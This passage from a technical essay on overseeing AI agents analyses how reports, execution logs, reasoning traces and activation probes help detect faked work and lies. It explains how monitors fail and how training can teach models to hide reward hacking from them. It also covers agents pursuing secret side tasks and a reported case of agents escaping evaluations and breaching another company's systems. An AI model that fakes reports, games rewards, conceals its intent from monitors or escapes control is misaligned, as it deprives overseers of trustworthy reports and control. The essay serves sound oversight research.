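The Bayes error falls from 0.40 to 0.29. The check alone would give 0.30, so the form now lowers the error by only one percentage point. The best rule flags everything the check flags, plus everything in form C.

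If the check fires on 90% of faked work and 10% of honest work, the Bayes error using both the check and the form is 0.10, the same as for the check alone. Form C is three times as common among faked reports as among honest ones, but a silent check is nine times as common among honest ones, so no form can reverse the check's result. The form still adds about 0.02 bits of information. When the check is silent, a form C report has a 25% chance of being faked and a form A report about 7%, which could help an overseer decide what to review first.

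When bad behaviour is rare, a useful channel may not lower the error rate. If only one report in ten is faked, even a form C report that sets off the weaker check has just a 44% chance of being faked, so the best rule still flags nothing and the Bayes error stays at 0.10. But the best possible AUROC rises from 0.63 to 0.75, so AUROC or log loss is a better measure of what a channel adds.

These results depend on the check being independent of the form, given whether a report is honest or faked. A second judge that reads only the form and flags form C would also flag faked reports three times as often as honest ones, but it would add no information.

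### Training with and without the channel

Overseers rarely know such probabilities, so they have to compare trained detectors. The comparison uses the same model, cases, labels and training settings throughout, and changes only the input:

1. the existing input alone
2. the existing input and the channel
3. the existing input and a shuffled channel, in which each case receives the channel's value from another case chosen at random.

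Comparing the channel alone with the existing input alone can give the wrong answer. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) discusses this problem for classifiers that predict a word's part of speech from the internal layers of a language model. A layer might encode the part of speech only for ambiguous words. Most words aren't ambiguous, so this layer would predict worse than the word itself, even though it adds the part of speech in the cases where the word alone doesn't determine it.

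Hewitt and colleagues therefore trained one classifier on the word's basic representation together with the layer, and another on the basic representation with zeros in place of the layer. The difference between their scores estimates the usable information that the layer adds. When the word and the layer were scored separately, the first layer of ELMo, an older model, seemed to provide 0.20 bits beyond the word, and the second layer 0.16. The joint comparison gave 0.22 and 0.20, so half of the apparent loss between layers was information already in the basic representation.

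A shuffled channel is a stricter control than zeros because the detector still processes inputs of the same length and variety. If version 3 does as well as version 2, the gain over version 1 must come from something other than the channel's content, such as extra adjustable weights. If version 2 beats version 3 but not version 1, the channel probably contains evidence, but the extra input hurts the detector more than the evidence helps. A shorter record or more labels might fix that.

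Version 3 needs its own training run. Training version 2 and shuffling the channel only at test time takes less computation, but Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, show why this can mislead. Shuffling one of two related inputs creates combinations that were absent from the detector's training data, such as pregnant men, and its behaviour on them is little guide to its behaviour on real cases. In their simulation, two of ten inputs were strongly correlated. With random forests and neural networks, test-time shuffling ranked these two above three others that were equally important, and often above one that was more important. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) raises the same objection and proposes limited shuffles that stay closer to real data.

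If a detector receives the same report twice, the second copy adds no information. The detector may still rely partly on that copy, so its score can fall if the overseer shuffles it at test time. A detector trained with shuffled copies learns to use the original, so its score should fall little or not at all.

### When a detector is too weak to use the channel

A detector may gain nothing from a channel because it can't use the evidence, as with the linear classifier that received both the claim and the log. The overseer should therefore repeat all three versions with a larger model. The results might look like these invented AUROCs:

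| What the detector receives | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Report | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Report and log | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Report and shuffled log | 0.61 | 0.64 |

An overseer who had tried only the small model would have rejected a valuable log. If neither model improves when given the logs, the logs may add no information, or both models may be too weak to use it. Planting an easily detected signal in the logs can at least rule out a fault, such as software that truncates them.

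The overseer should test all versions on the same cases, which makes small gains easier to detect. Suppose that, out of 1,000 cases, the version with the log is right on 60 that the version without it gets wrong, and wrong on 30 that the other version gets right. The error rate then falls by 3 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.9 points. With separate test sets of 1,000 cases each and error rates around 20%, the standard error would be about 1.8 points. Training results also vary by chance, so the overseer should train each version several times from different random starting points.

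### Whether a gain means new information

A gain shows that the channel helps this detector, but the evidence may already have been in the report. A summary of the report can help a small model even though its conditional mutual information given the report is zero. An overseer may not mind, because the detector improves either way. But a stronger detector might not need the summary, whereas no detector could recover a log's contents from a report that doesn't reflect them.

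These cases are surprisingly hard to tell apart using data alone. Suppose the existing inputs vary continuously, as text embeddings do, and a test raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time on every distribution where the channel adds nothing. Shah and Peters (2018) prove in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that when the channel does add something, any such test detects this at most 5% of the time, whatever the sample size.

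The result does not apply if the existing input takes only a few values. In the three-form example, the overseer can compare honest and faked reports within each form. If the check fires more often on faked reports than on honest reports of the same form, it adds information.

For other inputs, Shah and Peters propose a test that depends on good predictions. For a channel that produces a single number, the overseer predicts both the number and the label from the report, multiplies the two prediction errors for each case, and averages the products. If the channel adds nothing and both predictions are accurate enough, the average should be close to zero. A weak detector can spoil the test because both predictions may miss the same evidence in the report, which the overseer would then wrongly attribute to the channel.

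The test can also miss a perfect channel. In the exclusive-or example, a recorded test run makes a report more likely to be inaccurate when the agent claims no run, and less likely when it claims one. These relationships cancel in the average, so the test finds no relationship even though the log and the claim together show whether each report is accurate. Knowing how the channel works is often the best evidence of whether it adds information. A log that the software records during the work can contain facts that a summary can't, because the summary's writer had no access to them.

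### Channels that the agent cannot influence

A channel that works on past cases may stop working if the agent can change its readings. Mahran analyses an agent that fully controls one channel while the others give their true readings. The overseer rejects any set of readings that no single situation could have produced. The agent can then pass off one situation as another only if every other channel gives the same reading for both.

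Suppose an agent writes its own report, while separate software records which tests ran and whether they passed. The agent can't claim that a failed test passed without contradicting the log, but it can still claim that the tests covered a function they never ran, because the log would be the same either way. A record of which functions the tests executed would expose that false claim. A longer explanation from the agent would not, since the agent controls that too.

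The result requires the overseer to compare the log with the report, because a monitor that reads only one of them can miss a false claim in the report. Mahran also assumes exact readings, but a real log may have gaps that make an honest report look inconsistent.

### Pooling several outputs from one source

An overseer can also collect more outputs from the same agent. To see how much this helps, we can start with the most that any detector can learn from one output.

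Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, derive an upper limit:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

At any cut-off, a detector's detection rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most the TV, and the detection rate can't exceed 1. AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate, and the largest area within these two limits gives the formula. With a TV of 0.2, AUROC can be at most 0.68. The three-form report has that TV, but its best possible AUROC is 0.63, so the limit isn't always reachable.

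Sadasivan and colleagues used this limit to argue that reliable detection of AI-written text becomes harder as language models improve, because the distribution of their text should get closer to that of human text. An AUROC above 0.9 requires a TV of at least 0.55. Catching 90% of AI texts while falsely flagging only 1% of human texts requires a TV of at least 0.89.

The mathematics is sound, but the evidence that TV is shrinking is limited. To estimate the TV between human text and the output of GPT-2 models, the researchers sorted all tokens into five groups and replaced each token with its group's label. The estimates fell as the models grew. However, merging tokens can lower the TV but not raise it, so a small TV between sequences of labels doesn't show that the full texts are nearly inseparable.

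Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues object in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) that overseers often have more than one text. For example, someone who suspects that a social media account is a bot can read hundreds of its posts. If the posts are all drawn independently from one source, the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of human and bot collections approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of posts grows, unless individual human and bot posts have identical distributions.

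The three-form report shows how this works. Suppose that an agent is either always honest or always faking, and that its reports are independent. For each form, we multiply the honest share by the faked share and take the square root:

√(0.6 × 0.4) + √(0.3 × 0.3) + √(0.1 × 0.3) ≈ 0.963

The lowest balanced error after n reports is at most 0.963ⁿ/2. This bound is 7.6% after 50 reports and 1.2% after 100, while the actual lowest error for a single report is 40%. The best rule adds up the evidence from all the reports, which here depends only on how many take form A and how many take form C.

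According to Chakraborty and colleagues, the number of texts needed grows in proportion to 1/TV², so halving the TV requires four times as many. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) call this growth exponential in *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection*, but their formula contains only the square. The formula is best read as giving a number of texts that is always enough, because some differences need far fewer. For example, if 20% of faked reports contain a mark that honest reports never have, the TV is again 0.2, but the balanced error after 20 reports is 0.6%, compared with about 11% for the three forms.

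### Evidence from the text-detection experiments

Chakraborty and colleagues tested their claim on news articles and Wikipedia passages, along with AI-generated continuations of the same openings. The AUROC of ready-made detectors rose from about 0.5 on short texts to about 0.9 on longer ones. This supports the claim fairly well, because a longer text gives a detector more evidence from the same source.

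Two other results are less convincing. A simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 with one text to 0.97 with two. If its scores followed bell curves of equal width, a second independent text would raise 0.73 only to about 0.81. Pairing the texts may have given the classifier more training examples, or placed the same passage in both training and test pairs. The researchers also estimated that the best possible AUROC rises from 0.58 for single words to 0.97 for sequences of six. But few six-word sequences occur twice in a collection of 500 human and 500 AI passages, so this measure would separate even two sets of human passages almost completely. Comparing two such sets would show how much of the rise is an artefact.

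The two theorems are compatible because one limits what a detector can learn from a single text and the other applies to a growing collection of texts. A teacher with one short essay faces the first limit, even if a website could identify the same writer from a thousand posts.

### When pooling fails

Pooling works poorly when bad acts are rare. If an agent fakes only 1% of its reports, the TV between its reports and those of an always-honest agent is 0.002 instead of 0.2. By the same calculation, the overseer now needs about 650,000 reports to guarantee a balanced error of 1.2%. Even then, the overseer would learn only that the agent sometimes fakes its work, not which reports to reject. If one bad act could do serious damage, the evidence would come too late to prevent it.

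Dependent outputs also provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. If an agent picks one form for each project and uses it throughout, 50 reports from five projects amount to five observations. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their theorem to texts in dependent groups, such as sentences on the same topic. The number of texts needed then includes an extra term that grows with the size of each group and the strength of the dependence. If all the texts belong to one strongly dependent group, this term grows as fast as the number of texts, so there may never be enough.

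Honest sources also differ from one another. Ghosal and colleagues criticise the assumption that all human writing follows one distribution, but the theorem about pooled texts also compares a single human distribution with a single AI one. Some honest agents might use form C in 30% of their reports because they are terse about unfinished work. With enough reports, a detector could identify such an agent's style almost perfectly without showing whether the agent was faking. The overseer therefore needs labelled reports from many honest and many faking agents, and should test the pooled detector on agents absent from its training data.

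Pooling fails completely when good and bad outputs are independent and have identical distributions. If the software sends "Task finished" after every run, a thousand messages provide no more evidence than one.

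## What reasoning traces, activations and execution checks have added

Researchers have measured what detectors gain from information beyond an agent's actions and answers. This includes reasoning traces, which are the text a model writes before it acts or answers; activations, which are the numbers its internal layers compute; and execution checks, which record what actually happened, independently of the model. The most useful studies change only the detector's input, but even then a gain may come from evidence the detector already had.

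### Three audits with different bottlenecks

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) used three tasks to vary how much of a model an auditor's detector could access, how many queries it learned from, and how large it was.

In one task, an auditor sends queries to a company's yes-or-no classifier. The company returns either the true answer or the classifier's answer to a similar query from the opposite class, and a detector has to tell which. The researchers trained 1,500 small classifiers, each on its own random data, and tested the detector on classifiers not used to train it. With only the queries and answers as input, the detector had an AUROC of about 0.50, regardless of its size or the number of queries it was trained on.

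This result follows from the design, in which every query appears once with its true answer and once with the opposite one. A "yes" is therefore about as likely to be false as true for anyone who doesn't know the classifier. Only adding a new channel helped. The classifier's raw score, which shows how confident it is, raised the average AUROC by 0.08. The hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06, and the one nearest the input added 0.05, bringing the average to about 0.69.

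Another task was to estimate how much a classifier's average predictions differ between two groups of people. This difference depends only on the classifier's outputs, so an auditor who sees them already has the evidence. More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smallest detectors, while access to hidden layers reduced it by 0.01 to 0.03.

The last task was lie detection on transcripts from Liars' Bench. Four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters had to say whether a statement was true, under instructions either to be truthful or to deceive. The detector was given the question and the reply but not the instructions. Adding activations from the hidden layer nearest the output raised AUROC by 0.13 on average, and no further layer added more than 0.01. With these activations, a detector trained on 100 transcripts reached 0.92, slightly better than one trained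 on 3,000 without them (0.90). Training on 3,000 transcripts with these activations raised AUROC to 0.98.

The hidden layer may have added little new information about the label. A lie here is a wrong answer to a question that the model can answer correctly, so a judge who knows the facts could probably spot most lies from the text alone. The detector in the study received only scrambled word counts and had at most 30,000 adjustable weights, so it almost certainly could not encode those facts. The hidden layer came from a model that could answer the questions correctly. Much of the gain therefore probably came from information that was already in the transcript and that a stronger detector could have used.

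The gain also depended heavily on the kind of lie. With all layers and the most data, AUROC averaged 0.99 on the kind used in training but 0.67 on other kinds. When models gave wrong answers to hazardous questions, AUROC fell to 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral. Cooney and colleagues found that some of the labels in that setting are wrong, which may account for part of the drop. More training data usually made performance on new kinds of lies slightly worse. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the detector had partly learned to recognise the instruction to lie.

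### Activations and hidden beliefs

Cooney and colleagues had already found that detectors could fail on new kinds of lies. They compared a judge that reads the reasoning trace with three detectors that don't. Two are activation probes. One reads the activations behind the model's answer, and the other reads them when the model replies to "did you lie in the last message?". The third uses only the probabilities that the model gives to "yes" and "no" on 50 unrelated questions.

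| Detector | Median balanced accuracy when a prompt tells the model to lie | Median balanced accuracy when training has taught it to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on a follow-up question | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Probabilities on unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A few months later, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, tested larger probes on seven of the same types of model and one of their own. They trained the probes on about 153,000 transcripts, and the largest probes read several layers and many tokens at once. The probes' AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 on five of the eight models. It was 0.81 and 0.83 on two that hide what they believe about the user's gender, and 0.63 on one that deliberately does badly at maths. The earlier probes had a median AUROC of 0.75. They were probably weak detectors that understated how much activations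 reveal about lies that come from training, although the two test sets differ.

The models' output probabilities gave a similar result without the new probes. When each model was asked whether it had answered truthfully, comparing the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no" produced a median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for one of the large probes. For these models, an overseer with access to output probabilities might not need the activations.

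Another test gives better evidence that activations can contain something the text does not. Two models fine-tuned from the same original both deny having a particular hidden goal, but only one has it. With the reasoning removed, their transcripts have the same structure, so a text monitor has no evidence about which model is lying. A probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. With only two models, the probe could have been detecting some other difference between them, but it was trained on different lies, which makes this less likely.

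Activations show what a model represents in one situation, which may differ from what it represents in another. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to recommend a fictional cloud company, but only to enterprise customers, and to deny doing so. Their probe detected the denials to enterprise customers almost perfectly. When the same model denied having the goal to users on a free tier, the probe flagged 2% of the denials at a 2% false-alarm rate, no better than guessing. The researchers suggest that the model's free-tier persona may not "believe" that it has the goal.

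They also tested probes on agents that carry out a user's task and, in some runs, a secret side task they were instructed to complete. They compared the probes with text monitors, which are language models that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning or system prompt. On two benchmarks, SHADE-Arena and BashArena, the probes reached AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980, against 0.977 and 0.976 for the best text monitors. These differences are small, but at a 1% false-alarm rate the best probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more side-task steps than one strong monitor, Kimi K3, on the largest Qwen model.

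The comparison may favour the probes, because the agents' instructions affected their activations and the text monitors didn't see the system prompt. Some commercial monitors also did worse because their providers blocked many of the requests. The probes might improve with more training data, because their scores on SHADE-Arena were still rising when the data ran out.

### Limits on what internal access can show

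According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026), an ideal monitor that reads both the transcript and the activations can outperform an ideal transcript monitor only on claims that can't be decided from the transcript. A weak monitor may also gain from activations on claims that the transcript is enough to decide, as the word-count detector probably did on Liars' Bench.

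His own experiment concerns a tool that translates activations into English explanations. He tested whether an explanation fits the activation it came from better than alternatives do. It fit better than explanations of other conversations in all 320 comparisons, but it fit better than copies of itself with one false claim only 60.2% of the time. The standard error was 6.7 points, so the second result is barely distinguishable from guessing. The test was generous, because the scoring program could consult the real activation, which a human reader can't. The explanations seem to identify the conversation without being reliable about its details. All the claims could be checked against the conversation, so the experiment doesn't show how well the tool would reveal a hidden plan.

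Small gains credited to internal access may also come from chance variation in training. Mohammad and colleagues built a detector that reads hidden states and scored it on whether its verdicts stay the same after changes that shouldn't matter, such as rewording. It scored 0.72, against 0.67 for the best single rival. But combining four runs of a rival with different random seeds raised the score to 0.71, so averaging out random variation helped nearly as much as the new design.

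### What reasoning traces add to actions

Reasoning traces help most when an agent's actions look innocent. Shiromani (2026), in *A False Average*, studied reward hacks, in which an agent earns its reward through a loophole instead of doing the task. In the Terminal Wrench collection, the actions alone revealed about 77% of the hacks. A monitor that also read the reasoning caught about 95% of the rest. If it still caught every hack revealed by the actions, it would catch about 99% overall.

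This gain depends on the mix of cases. If 95% of the hacks were visible in the actions, the same monitor would gain less than five points. Shiromani therefore recommends reporting accuracy separately for cases where detection depends on the reasoning. When the reasoning misrepresents the agent's intent, the monitor catches 4% to 11% of these cases, while its overall catch rate falls by only about 25 points. The effect was smaller in a set of hacks by live agents, where the monitor still caught 13 of the 16 cases with innocent-looking actions. Of the defences he tried, only information from outside the trace helped much.

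Final answers can omit evidence that the reasoning trace still contains. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) examines models that pass their input through the same layers several times. Monitors that saw only the final answer did much worse than monitors that saw only the reasoning or the whole exchange. In some examples, the reasoning explicitly showed that a cue in the prompt had influenced the model. With more passes, the final answer became shorter and left out the cue's influence, even though the researchers had asked for a brief explanation. These examples were chosen as illustrations, so they don't show how common the pattern is.

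A model can misbehave without leaving evidence in its reasoning trace. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) states that, for monitoring to work, the incriminating part of the reasoning must appear in the trace in a form the monitor can read whenever a harmful action requires reasoning. This condition fails if the model reasons illegibly, in code, or without writing anything down. Traces are likely to be most informative about difficult misbehaviour, because a model may not need to write anything to skip an easy test but would find it harder to carry out a long plan without notes.

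### Measuring monitorability

Researchers at OpenAI, led by Guan, published a set of monitorability tests in 2025 that other developers now use. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) describes three kinds:

- Intervention tests change something in the prompt, such as adding a hint, and check whether the model's behaviour changes. The monitor then has to detect the influence.
- Process tests use problems with a known, limited set of solution paths. The monitor has to identify the path that the model took.
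- Outcome-property tests ask the monitor to find evidence of a known property of the output, such as whether an action might be harmful.

Intervention tests can easily exaggerate an effect. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes drawing 30 responses with the intervention and 30 without it. Researchers keep only the prompts on which the intervention made a difference, then estimate the effect from separate responses. Using the same responses for both steps would favour prompts whose effect looked large by chance.

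*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) gives the usual score, which multiplies two rates:

monitorability score = share of bad cases caught × share of good cases cleared

A monitor that catches 90% of bad cases and clears 80% of good ones scores 0.72. Flagging everything scores 0, and flagging at random scores at most 0.25. The same paper treats monitorability as a property of the model under test, independent of the monitor's abilities. But the score always comes from a particular monitor, so a low score could mean that the trace lacks evidence or that the monitor is a weak detector.

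Trace length also affects the score because longer traces are generally easier to monitor, so the Beam team compared models at similar output lengths. DiffusionGemma, which generates text in blocks instead of word by word, was about as monitorable as the ordinary Gemma model, even though it wrote less reasoning on every test. Its developers note that it still writes the blocks one after another, which may partly explain the similarity.

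The measured benefit of a trace also depends on the baseline. Anwar and colleagues define this benefit as the accuracy an ideal monitor gains over one that sees only the prompt. An overseer who already reads the agent's actions needs a baseline monitor that sees both the prompt and the actions, and the gain over it may be much smaller.

### A verified record that models use badly

Execution checks can provide evidence that is in neither the agent's account nor its actions, but a detector may not use that evidence well. Nik Khah (2026) shows this with a game in *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*. In each round, a player chooses between two options, exactly one of which earns a point, and a reporter says what the choice earned. After four rounds the reports reverse, either because the options have swapped values or because the reporter has started saying the opposite of the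 truth.

Both explanations always predict the same reports, so watching longer can't separate them. Everitt and colleagues proved a general version of this in 2017 and proposed giving the learner richer data about the source of its rewards. Nik Khah supplied such data by adding a verified record of one round. If the record shows 0 points in round five, a reporter that said 0 is honest and one that said 1 is lying. One record is enough because, under the rules of the game, a reporter that starts lying never stops.

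He also included cases in which the reports don't reverse, either because nothing changed or because the values swapped and the reporter began lying at the same time. Without the record, no detector can be right more than half the time on the balanced set. With it, comparing two numbers gives the right answer every time. Three language models had to answer with a single letter and no written reasoning:

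| Situation | Qwen 32B | Qwen 72B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest reporter, values unchanged | 84.4% | 61.7% | 74.2% |
| Honest reporter, values swapped | 75.8% | 41.8% | 52.3% |
| Lying reporter, values unchanged | 93.4% | 100% | 99.6% |
| Lying reporter, values swapped | 93.8% | 100% | 99.6% |

Overall accuracy was between 76% and 87%. The record clearly helped, but the models missed much of its benefit, and nearly all the errors by the two larger models were false accusations. If 10 of 1,000 reporters were lying and no values had changed, Qwen 72B would flag all 10 but also about 380 honest reporters, so fewer than 3% of its accusations would be correct.

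Difficulty reading the prompt explains only part of the problem. When the prompt stated that the reporter was honest and nothing had changed, the three models answered correctly 96% to 100% of the time. Adding a record that agreed with the reporter lowered Llama's accuracy from 96% to 71%. With swapped values, Llama was right only 74% of the time even when the prompt stated the answer, so its low score on swapped values is partly a reading problem.

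Irrelevant details also affected the verdicts on honest reporters. The Qwen models were 24 to 35 percentage points less accurate when the record was about round six instead of round five. Llama's accuracy depended more on which letter stood for "honest".

Models didn't always apply a correct verdict to a related decision. In a separate question about two new options, the player should have reversed what a lying reporter said. Even in games where the Qwen models had correctly identified the reporter as a liar, they followed its report more than 80% of the time.

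The models date from 2024, and Nik Khah acknowledges that they might do better if they could reason first. An overseer could also avoid the problem by having a program compare the record with the report. For less structured records, a written procedure may help, as it did when GPT-6 Astra checked coding agents' reports in the study by Yang and colleagues.

An execution check also loses its value if the agent can edit the tests or the log, which researchers call measurement tampering.

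### When training removes the evidence

A channel can stop providing evidence if developers train a model on a score that depends on that channel. In the three-form example, faked reports take form C three times as often as honest ones. Suppose a detector flags form C and training penalises the agent for every flag. The agent might fake less work, or it might fake just as much but switch some of its form C reports to form A until its faked reports have the same distribution as honest ones. In the second case, the TV falls from 0.2 to 0, and the lowest balanced error rises from 40% to 50%.

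The number of alarms falls whether the agent has improved or learned to conceal its behaviour, so the overseer can't tell which happened by counting them. The detector's score on old labelled cases doesn't help either, because it stays the same. To find out, the overseer needs new cases from the trained agent, with labels that come from outside the channel.

Baker and colleagues observed this problem in reasoning traces in 2025. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) reports that their monitor detected more reward hacking when it read the reasoning than when it saw only the outcome, but that under strong training pressure models learned to hack without revealing their intent in the trace. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite reports from OpenAI and Anthropic of training runs that accidentally put pressure on the models' reasoning. Keeping traces away from the programs that calculate rewards removes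 the direct form of this pressure.

Some pressure may remain, because a reward for the final answer also shapes the reasoning that leads to it. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) studies models trained with a reward for something other than what their developers wanted. The highest monitorability value was 0.34, and the monitor failed mainly by missing hacks. Replacing gpt-4.1-mini with the much newer gpt-5.6-luna as the monitor raised two versions of the monitorability score by only 0.09 and 0.12 on average.

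The researchers conclude that a better monitor helps only when the trace contains information about the rewarded behaviour. In their coding tests, the monitors succeeded when the trace included a draft solution, which they could check. This makes missing evidence a plausible explanation for the failures, but testing two monitors isn't enough to establish that the traces were inseparable.

Training can also make traces more informative. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* describes a method by Turpin and colleagues that teaches models to admit using reward hacks, which reduced the number that went undetected. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* presents better monitorability as a by-product of reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. The effect of training on traces may therefore depend on what the reward measures, and an overseer has to test the model again afterwards.

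Less is known about how activations change under such pressure. Cooney and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a probe, though they did not train models to evade their detectors. The follow-up probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 when a prompt told a model to hide its belief about the user's gender, but it did worse on models that had learned the same behaviour through training. The larger probes of Hollinsworth and colleagues did better on these models, so fine-tuning had not removed all the evidence.

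### Gain, cost and durability

The gains in this table come from different tasks and use different measures, so they don't rank the channels.

| Channel | Measured gain | Main cost | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | Caught about 95% of the hacks that actions alone did not reveal (Shiromani) | A second model has to read a long text | Training can remove the evidence, even without anyone intending it |
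| Activations | Raised AUROC by 0.13 on a familiar kind of lie (Goyal and colleagues) | Access to the model's internals, and labelled lies for training | Often poor on new kinds of lies, and little tested under training pressure |
| Verified record | Raised accuracy from 50% to between 76% and 87% (Nik Khah) | Someone has to establish the real outcome | Good while the agent can't alter the check |

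Activation probes take the least computation, because the monitored model has already calculated the activations. The largest probe that Hollinsworth and colleagues used on a model with 397 billion parameters has only about 7 million. They describe competing text monitors as taking orders of magnitude more computation to run. On BashArena, they had Kimi K3 score only every fourth step.

Lack of access is often the main obstacle to using probes. Companies are reluctant to show outsiders a model's internals, partly to protect trade secrets. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Goyal and colleagues report that they could not query the main model involved, let alone read its activations.

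Anyone can read a verified record, by contrast, but creating one may require running hidden tests, inspecting a database or paying an expert. An overseer can limit this effort by checking only a random sample of cases, which also provides fresh labels for testing whether the channels that take less effort still work.

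## What each verdict permits the overseer to do

When a detector fails, the right response depends on the verdict. The overseer may need to improve the detector, look for other evidence or limit what the agent is allowed to do.

| Verdict | Evidence it needs | Claim the overseer may write down | Sensible next step | Step it rules out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak detector | Another detector with clearly lower error on the same inputs | "These inputs allow an error at least this low on these cases" | More labels, a larger model or a better instruction | Relying on the weak signal in the meantime |
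| Separable, but not by feasible means | A hint or key that exposes the difference, and a reason to think that finding it unaided is hard | "The evidence is in the input, but we know no affordable way to extract it" | Obtain the key, or require inputs that are easier to check | Counting on ordinary training to find the difference |
| Inseparable from these inputs | An argument from how the inputs arise | "No detector that sees only these inputs beats chance on these cases" | A new channel, a restriction on the agent, or rewards that don't depend on the distinction | More labels or larger models on the same inputs |
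| Undetermined | Failed detectors that did find planted signals | "None of the detectors we tried had an error below this level" | Another round of tests with a fixed budget | Claiming that the behaviours are inseparable, or that a larger model will separate them |

### While the detector is still weak

A better detector shows that the input contains usable evidence, so spending more on labels and capacity makes sense. It doesn't make the detector already in use more reliable. The overseer can switch to the better one if it is ready, but it may be too slow or expensive to run on every case.

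One solution is to screen first with a detector that needs little compute. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* describes a system in which small activation probes screen most activity, a language model reviews what they flag, and an investigating agent examines the cases that still look suspicious. The later stages can't catch what the first one misses. If the screen catches 70% of bad cases and the reviewer recognises 90% of those, the system catches 63%. OpenAI therefore sets its probes to miss as little as possible and accepts more false alarms.

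A weak detector is riskier as a reward than as a monitor. It misses some faked reports in either role, but training with it as a reward can also teach the agent to write more reports of the kind it misses.

When the difference exists but no feasible detector finds it, the overseer can change the task. If encrypted files could hide what an agent did, the overseer can forbid them. The overseer can also require the agent to supply evidence. For example, an agent that claims to have fixed a crash might have to provide an input that crashes the old program but not the new one, which the overseer can confirm by running both. This rule would reject some honest work, because an honest agent may not find such an input either.

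### When the inputs are the limit

If good and bad behaviour are inseparable in the data, more labels only help the overseer measure the failure more precisely. The overseer can instead add a channel, such as an execution log, or restrict the agent so that bad behaviour does less harm. A restriction works even if no one can tell good behaviour from bad, but it also blocks useful actions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company should train its most advanced models without live internet access because it can't yet fully rely on their alignment to prevent harm.

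The overseer can also stop basing the agent's reward on a distinction that nobody can observe. If honest and faked reports look the same, a reward based on the report will be the same for both, and faking usually takes less work. The overseer could instead choose 10% of the tasks at random after the agent has finished, check their real outcomes, and train the agent only on those tasks. The reward would then favour honest work, even though honest and faked reports would still look the same.

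If the verdict is undetermined, the overseer has to treat the signal as useless when deciding what to trust, but not when deciding what to research. A company shouldn't give an agent access to its main database by relying on a monitor that has failed every test, even if a better monitor may be possible.

### Giving up too early and waiting too long

An overseer may abandon a monitor that could have worked, or wait for an improvement that can't come. To weigh these mistakes, suppose that another round of work on the detector costs $25,000 and a working monitor would save $200,000. The round is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 12.5%.

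At the start, the overseer thinks there is a 50% chance that a feasible detector exists, and that each round would find it with a probability of 40% if it does. The first round then has a 20% chance of success. Each failure makes it less likely that there is anything to find:

| Rounds failed so far | Chance that a feasible detector exists | Chance that the next round succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20% |
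| 1 | 37.5% | 15% |
| 2 | 26% | 11% |

The overseer should stop after two failures, although there is still about a one in four chance that a feasible detector exists. Stopping is a decision about money and doesn't justify claiming that the data are inseparable. The calculation assumes that the rounds are independent. If the second detector closely resembles the first, it will probably fail for the same reason, and the second round may not be worth paying for.

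The table leaves out harm that occurs during the wait. If each round takes a month and undetected faked work costs $40,000 a month, waiting costs more than the research. An independent test run or a restriction can reduce that harm while the research continues, so an overseer who puts one in place early can wait longer for results.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computation needed to run the models it covers. Staff are also expected to pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, so false alarms can interrupt legitimate work. Restrictions can also delay development, as when OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its safeguards.

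An overseer who gives up a monitor may have nothing comparable to replace it with. The Stack quotes Tomek Korbak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, as saying that monitoring reasoning traces "has no good substitute now". The Hugging Face break-in illustrates what can happen when monitors are not running. According to a Spanish-language news report, Diario TI's *OpenAI*, the incident began in evaluations where OpenAI's misalignment monitors were off. When the company later replayed the agents' behaviour, its current monitors raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI ran this test itself and had expanded the monitors after learning about the incident, so the result probably overstates how well the monitors would have worked at the time.

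### A weak signal can still direct audits

Most inputs overlap only partly, and an overseer can use a signal to choose which reports to audit first even if the signal can't justify accepting or rejecting them. Suppose an overseer receives 10,000 reports like those in the three-form example, and 1% are faked. As calculated earlier, 30 faked and 990 honest reports then take form C. Auditing all 1,020 catches 30 of the 100 fakes, provided an audit always reveals the truth. The same number of random audits would catch about ten.

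The overseer needs 34 audits to find each fake when using the signal and 100 when auditing at random. If an audit costs $50, finding a fake costs $1,700 with the signal and $5,000 without it. If each faked report does $3,000 of damage that an audit would prevent, auditing form C is worthwhile but auditing at random is not.

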